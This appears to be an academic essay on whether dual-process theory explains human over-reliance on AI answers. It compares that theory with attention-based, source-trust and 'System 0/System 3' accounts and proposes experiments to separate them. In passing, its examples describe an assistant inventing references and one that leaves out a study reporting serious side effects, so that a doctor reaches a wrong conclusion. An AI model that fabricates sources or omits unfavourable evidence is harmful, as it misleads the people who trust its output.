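If the only evidence that System 2 did not intervene is that a user accepted a wrong answer, it is circular to say that the user accepted it because System 2 did not intervene. Dual-process theory explains over-reliance only if it also predicts something that researchers can check separately. For example, it predicts that people will accept more wrong answers when a second task occupies their working memory.

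Critics have long doubted that the division into two kinds of thinking explains much. Kahneman himself was cautious about it, and *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) notes that he called the two systems "fictitious characters". Other explanations of why people follow advice do not need the division.

### What the critics object to

Magda Osman argued in 2004 that a single system could account for the evidence. In 2009 Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul complained of unclear concepts, questionable methods and too little data. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules and so do not differ in kind. Evans and Stanovich replied to these critics in their 2013 defence and conceded a good deal.

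Evans and Stanovich agree that the definitions are vague. Theorists have described the two kinds of thinking as implicit and explicit, impulsive and reflective, or associative and rule-based, and these pairs do not mean the same thing. Evans and Stanovich admit that they added to the confusion by grouping many theories together. They propose a narrow definition, in which only System 2 requires working memory.

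They also agree that the listed features do not always occur together. A touch typist, for example, hits the keys quickly and without effort but fully intends to write each word. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer pointed out that six either-or features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and that only two of these would occur if the features were perfectly aligned. Evans and Stanovich call this a straw man because they know of no theorist who claimed perfect alignment, and a theory needs only one feature that separates the two kinds of processing.

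David Melnikoff and John Bargh renewed the attack on dual-process theory in 2018, arguing that nobody had shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control are correlated. Gordon Pennycook and four colleagues, including De Neys, Evans and Stanovich, replied that the theory could rest on a single dichotomy. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) answered in *The Insidious Number Two* that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else yields no predictions. They also quoted passages in which their opponents still described one kind of thinking as fast and effortless and the other as slow and demanding.

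That answer is not fatal, because the use of working memory has observable consequences. If a judgement depends on working memory, occupying working memory should disrupt the judgement, and experimenters have tested this. The criticism does give another reason not to treat quick acceptance of an AI answer as unthinking, since a person can decide quickly and deliberately to trust a tool.

### Whether a single process would do

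Kruglanski and Gigerenzer see both "believe the expert" and "add up the prices" as rules, the second harder to apply, and say that people who are tired or busy use the easier one. Evans and Stanovich accept that all thinking can count as rule-following in some sense, but say this has no bearing on whether two different mechanisms carry it out. They also accept that a conflict between belief and logic shows only that two things influence the answer.

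Another objection is that thinking varies by degrees. Evans and Stanovich reply that the variation lies within System 2. One lawyer may reason carefully about an AI-drafted clause and another casually, but both are using working memory.

Their positive case rests on the experiments with deadlines and second tasks, on brain imaging, and on differences between people. Imaging studies found different brain areas active when people followed logic than when they followed belief. A single process working harder should mainly make the same areas more active, so the finding is some evidence against the simplest single-process account. It is weaker evidence against one in which different rules draw on different parts of the brain.

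Evans and four colleagues reported in 2010 that people of higher cognitive ability resisted believable but invalid conclusions only when they were instructed to reason logically. We would expect this if people need both the capacity to override a default and a reason to do so. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer could still argue that able people apply difficult rules more successfully once they choose to try.

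Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber first presented their account of reasoning as a dual-process theory, according to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, but by 2017 they had rejected the dual-process idea that intuition and reasoning come from two different kinds of mechanism.

Falk Lieder and three colleagues showed in 2018 how to explain mental effort without two systems. In their model, people learn from experience how much effort is worthwhile in each kind of situation. A user who has often caught an assistant inventing references, but never misspelling a word, would learn to check the references and not the spelling. The model does not require a System 2 that must already be running in order to decide to start.

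De Neys, whose own model keeps the two kinds of thinking, argued in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021) that no good evidence settles the dispute between single- and dual-process models, and that settling it would not matter to psychologists. Aliya Dewey disagreed. She proposed asking whether people commit extra mental resources to a problem in a single step or by degrees, arguing that the answer would show whether thinking runs on one type of algorithm or two. In *Analytic Engagement and the Perils of Reframing*, De Neys doubted that this would settle the dispute. In economics, *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) similarly calls it an open question whether dual-system models lead to choices that existing models would not.

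Researchers can study over-reliance without resolving much of this dispute. Someone who believes in a single process can still accept the claim that people tend to accept an answer unless something prompts them to examine it, and can recommend the same interface changes. The more important question is whether people accept AI answers because they fail to examine them at all or for a different reason.

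### Where people direct their attention

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias both come from how people allocate attention. Someone with several things to do will look less at whatever the automation is handling, especially if it has been reliable. This explanation came from research on cockpits and control rooms, where an operator cannot watch everything.

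The attention-based explanation predicts that people will over-rely mainly when something competes for their attention, and that those who miss an error will have looked less at the information that contradicts it. Under the default-interventionist model, people can accept an error even when they have nothing else to do and all the evidence is in plain view, because the answer feels right.

Some results favour the attention account. People in the 1993 flight simulation monitored the automation well when they had no other task, and radiologists looked less at images in which an AI had failed to mark a cancer.

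Other results fit this explanation less well. Shaw and Nave's participants worked on one short problem at a time, with no second task, and each question contained everything they needed to catch the error. They still followed most of the faulty advice they asked for.

People can also look at information without paying attention to it. In experiments published in 2012, Manzey and two colleagues recorded which readings people looked up before acting on an automated diagnosis. They concluded that some people follow a false diagnosis because they do not look up all the readings that would expose the error, some because they see the contradictory readings but discount them, and some because they look at the readings without taking them in.

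Only the first of these is a failure to look. Discounting a contradictory reading resembles rationalisation, or strong trust in the aid. Looking without taking anything in could fit either account, because a person who gives the evidence no thought has neither attended to it nor deliberated about it. The two accounts therefore differ clearly only about where people look and what else they are doing. If "attention" means every kind of mental processing, the attention account becomes as hard to refute as the vaguest versions of dual-process theory.

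### Trust in an expert source

Users may accept an assistant's answers because they think it knows more than they do, just as patients follow a doctor's advice. Few people would say those patients have failed to think. Users may be right to defer if the assistant really is more accurate, but the psychological claim is only that their belief about the source determines whether they accept its answers.

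On this account, the same advice should have the same effect whether it comes from an AI or a person, if people think both are equally expert. This fits the experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' performance about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. That result isn't evidence against dual-process theory, however, because a colleague's advice could serve as a default as easily as a machine's.

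If people judged answers only by their source, they would accept right and wrong answers from the same source equally often. In Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment, participants followed correct advice more often than faulty advice, and pay and feedback widened the gap in another of their experiments. People were therefore not judging by the source alone. Trust still mattered a great deal, since people who trusted AI more followed its errors more often.

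Dual-process theorists explain reliance on a source's reputation as a shortcut people use when they are not thinking hard. Shelly Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran tested this in 1994 with descriptions of a telephone answering machine. Participants who believed their opinion would have little effect judged the machine mostly by whether the description came from a credible source. Those who thought their opinion mattered gave more weight to the quality of the arguments, but when the arguments were ambiguous, the source's credibility also influenced how they interpreted them. An assistant's reputation may therefore affect even a user who reads its reasoning carefully.

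Kruglanski and Erik Thompson objected in 1999 that such experiments usually described the source in a few words and the arguments at length, which made judging by the source easier. When they gave people long, detailed information about the source's expertise, it had more influence on those who were motivated to think. Trusting a source can therefore take effort. A user can take in a badge reading "tested by doctors" at a glance, but has to think carefully to understand a ten-page report on an assistant's error rates, and may trust the assistant more after reading it.

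### A system before the other two

Several researchers think two systems are no longer enough to explain how people think with AI. In *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024) propose that AI tools, taken together, form a distinct psychological system alongside Kahneman's two. This system, which they call System 0, consists of the tasks people hand over to AI. Riva, who co-wrote the paper, describes it in later work as an artificial preprocessor that shapes the information reaching human thinking.

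The proposal does identify a problem that a focus on accepting answers can miss, which is that an assistant can mislead people by leaving evidence out. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant for the main studies of a drug, and it omits the one that found serious side effects. The doctor may read every listed study critically and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the list contains no false statement to reject. Batista and Griffiths showed with their number puzzle that selected evidence can mislead even a perfectly rational person.

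The selection need not be part of the doctor's psychology. Newspaper editors and librarians also decide what reaches a reader, and psychologists have not classed them as a system of the reader's mind. Kahneman's observation that people judge by the information at hand already covers the reader's side of the problem. In *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger doubts that people who do not use ChatGPT are "really fundamentally that different" from those who do. If AI were a new part of the mind, we would expect a larger difference, though a few years of use may be too short to produce one.

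### System 3 and its routes

Shaw and Nave place AI after Systems 1 and 2 instead of before them. Their System 3 is automated, data-driven reasoning that happens outside the brain and responds to the user. They describe several routes from a problem to a response, and most have an obvious counterpart in the default-interventionist model.

| Route | What happens | In default-interventionist terms |
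|---|---|---|
| Intuition | The person gives the first answer that comes to mind | The default stands |
| Deliberation | The person senses a conflict and works out an answer | System 2 steps in |
| Cognitive offloading | The person keeps reasoning and uses AI as an aid | System 2 steps in and uses a tool |
| Cognitive surrender | After brief thought, the person takes the AI's answer unchecked | A default from outside stands |
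| Autopilot | The AI's output becomes the response without any human thought | Nobody makes a judgement |
| Mixed routes | The person checks an answer before adopting it, or finds reasons for it afterwards | System 2 tests or rationalises |

Shaw and Nave say that surrender bypasses deliberation, but they describe it as passing briefly through System 1 on the way to the AI, and sometimes again on the way back. That makes it hard to distinguish from System 1 accepting an answer that System 2 never examines. Autopilot is a different route, but it would apply to cases such as an agent sending an email nobody has read. Participants who opened a chat window and typed an answer themselves cannot have taken that route.

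Adding System 3 also breaks the principle behind the original division, because Systems 1 and 2 differ in how thinking works, whereas System 3 differs from both in where thinking happens. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes System 3 as influencing decisions today as much as intuition and deliberation do. That may be true, but road maps also influence where drivers go, and explaining that influence doesn't require a separate mental system. Psychologists call it a "jangle fallacy" to assume that two names must refer to two different things, and "surrender" may be a new name for leaving a default unexamined.

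Shaw and Nave tried to separate surrender from a simple System 1 habit of deferring to AI. They reasoned that if people defer because they think the AI is accurate, feedback that reveals its errors should make them defer less. Participants did defer less when they received feedback and pay, as the simpler account predicts.

The mental shortcut did not disappear, but the participants had little chance to learn. The assistant was available on six problems and wrong on about three of them. A participant who consulted it about half the time would have received feedback on only one or two of its errors, which is too little experience to expect the shortcut to vanish.

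A few of Shaw and Nave's suggestions do go beyond the default-interventionist model:

- They suggest that people may come to believe the AI's reasoning was their own. Researchers could test this by asking people a week later which answers they had worked out themselves.
- They suggest that an AI answer can arrive before any intuition forms. If so, people who see "five cents" or "ten cents" straight away should often be unable to report any first answer of their own, even when asked immediately.
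- They suggest that repeated use changes people's intuitions. This would show up as new first answers on problems that people later solve without AI.

Their three experiments tested none of these claims. Even if all three claims were true, a default-interventionist could add them as facts about memory and learning. The results would still be useful, because we would learn something about AI users that the older model does not predict.

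### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Final answers alone cannot decide between these explanations, because each allows people to accept wrong advice. More detailed measurements could do better.

| Measurement | Unexamined default | Misdirected attention | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response times | People accept errors faster than they reject them | People spend less time on the evidence when busy | People accept faster when they trust the source more |
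| Added memory load | People accept more wrong answers, but not fewer right ones | People accept more errors if the load distracts them from the evidence | Little change if trust takes no effort |
| Eye tracking | People may look at contrary evidence and still accept | People who accept errors have looked less | People who trust more look less |
| First answers recorded before advice | People with a strong answer notice the conflict | A first answer helps if it makes people look again | People switch when they think the source knows better |

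**Response times** are the easiest evidence to collect and probably the least informative. De Neys found in 2006 that people answered faster when they got the "Linda problem" wrong by judging a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which suggests a fast default. *Rethinking fast and slow*, a reply by Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), recounts how Ian Krajbich and three colleagues challenged the use of such differences as evidence for two processes. Krajbich's team argued that people choose quickly whenever one option seems clearly better, whichever kind of thinking they use. By changing the payoffs in a money-sharing game, they could make selfish choices either faster or slower than generous ones. In the same way, a user may reject an absurd answer as quickly as they accept a plausible one.

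**Memory load** is a better test because the experimenter controls it. De Neys also gave people the Linda problem while they held something else in memory, and correct answers fell sharply. Researchers could do the same with AI advice. Suppose people normally accept 90% of an assistant's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If under load they still accept 90% of the right answers but 75% of the wrong ones, they have probably lost some ability to check. If they accept only 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, relying on the assistant must have taken some effort, as Kruglanski and Thompson's results suggest it can.

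If the load made no difference, the result would be harder to interpret. People might be trusting the source without effort, or they might not have been checking even without the load, which would leave it nothing to disrupt. The test therefore needs questions on which people who are not under load catch a good share of the errors.

Eye tracking can show whether someone looked at the evidence that an answer was wrong. Someone who never looked cannot have weighed it, which favours the attention account, although strong trust would also make looking seem unnecessary. If someone looked at the evidence and still accepted the error, there must be another explanation, and researchers would have to ask what the person remembered. A user who can recall the contradictory evidence has discounted it, while one who cannot may have looked without taking it in.

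**First answers**, given before people see the AI's advice, show whether the AI displaced an answer they already had. They are especially useful when the answers are numbers, because people can then settle on a figure between their own and the AI's. Suppose participants each guess that a jar holds 400 sweets, an AI tells them 1,000, and their final answers average 600. This could mean that everyone moved a third of the way towards the advice, which would suggest that people weigh the two sources against each other. It could also mean that a third of them adopted the AI's figure while the rest kept their own, which would suggest that one default replaces another. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick reported in 2009 that people given another person's estimate often choose one of the two figures instead of averaging them, so the group average can hide what individuals do.

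People who switch outright to the AI's estimate may still have thought about it and decided that the AI was far better at counting sweets. Adding a memory load would also help to test this. If people who began with a good estimate switch to bad advice more often under load, but switch to good advice no more often than without it, then they had been using working memory to tell good advice from bad.
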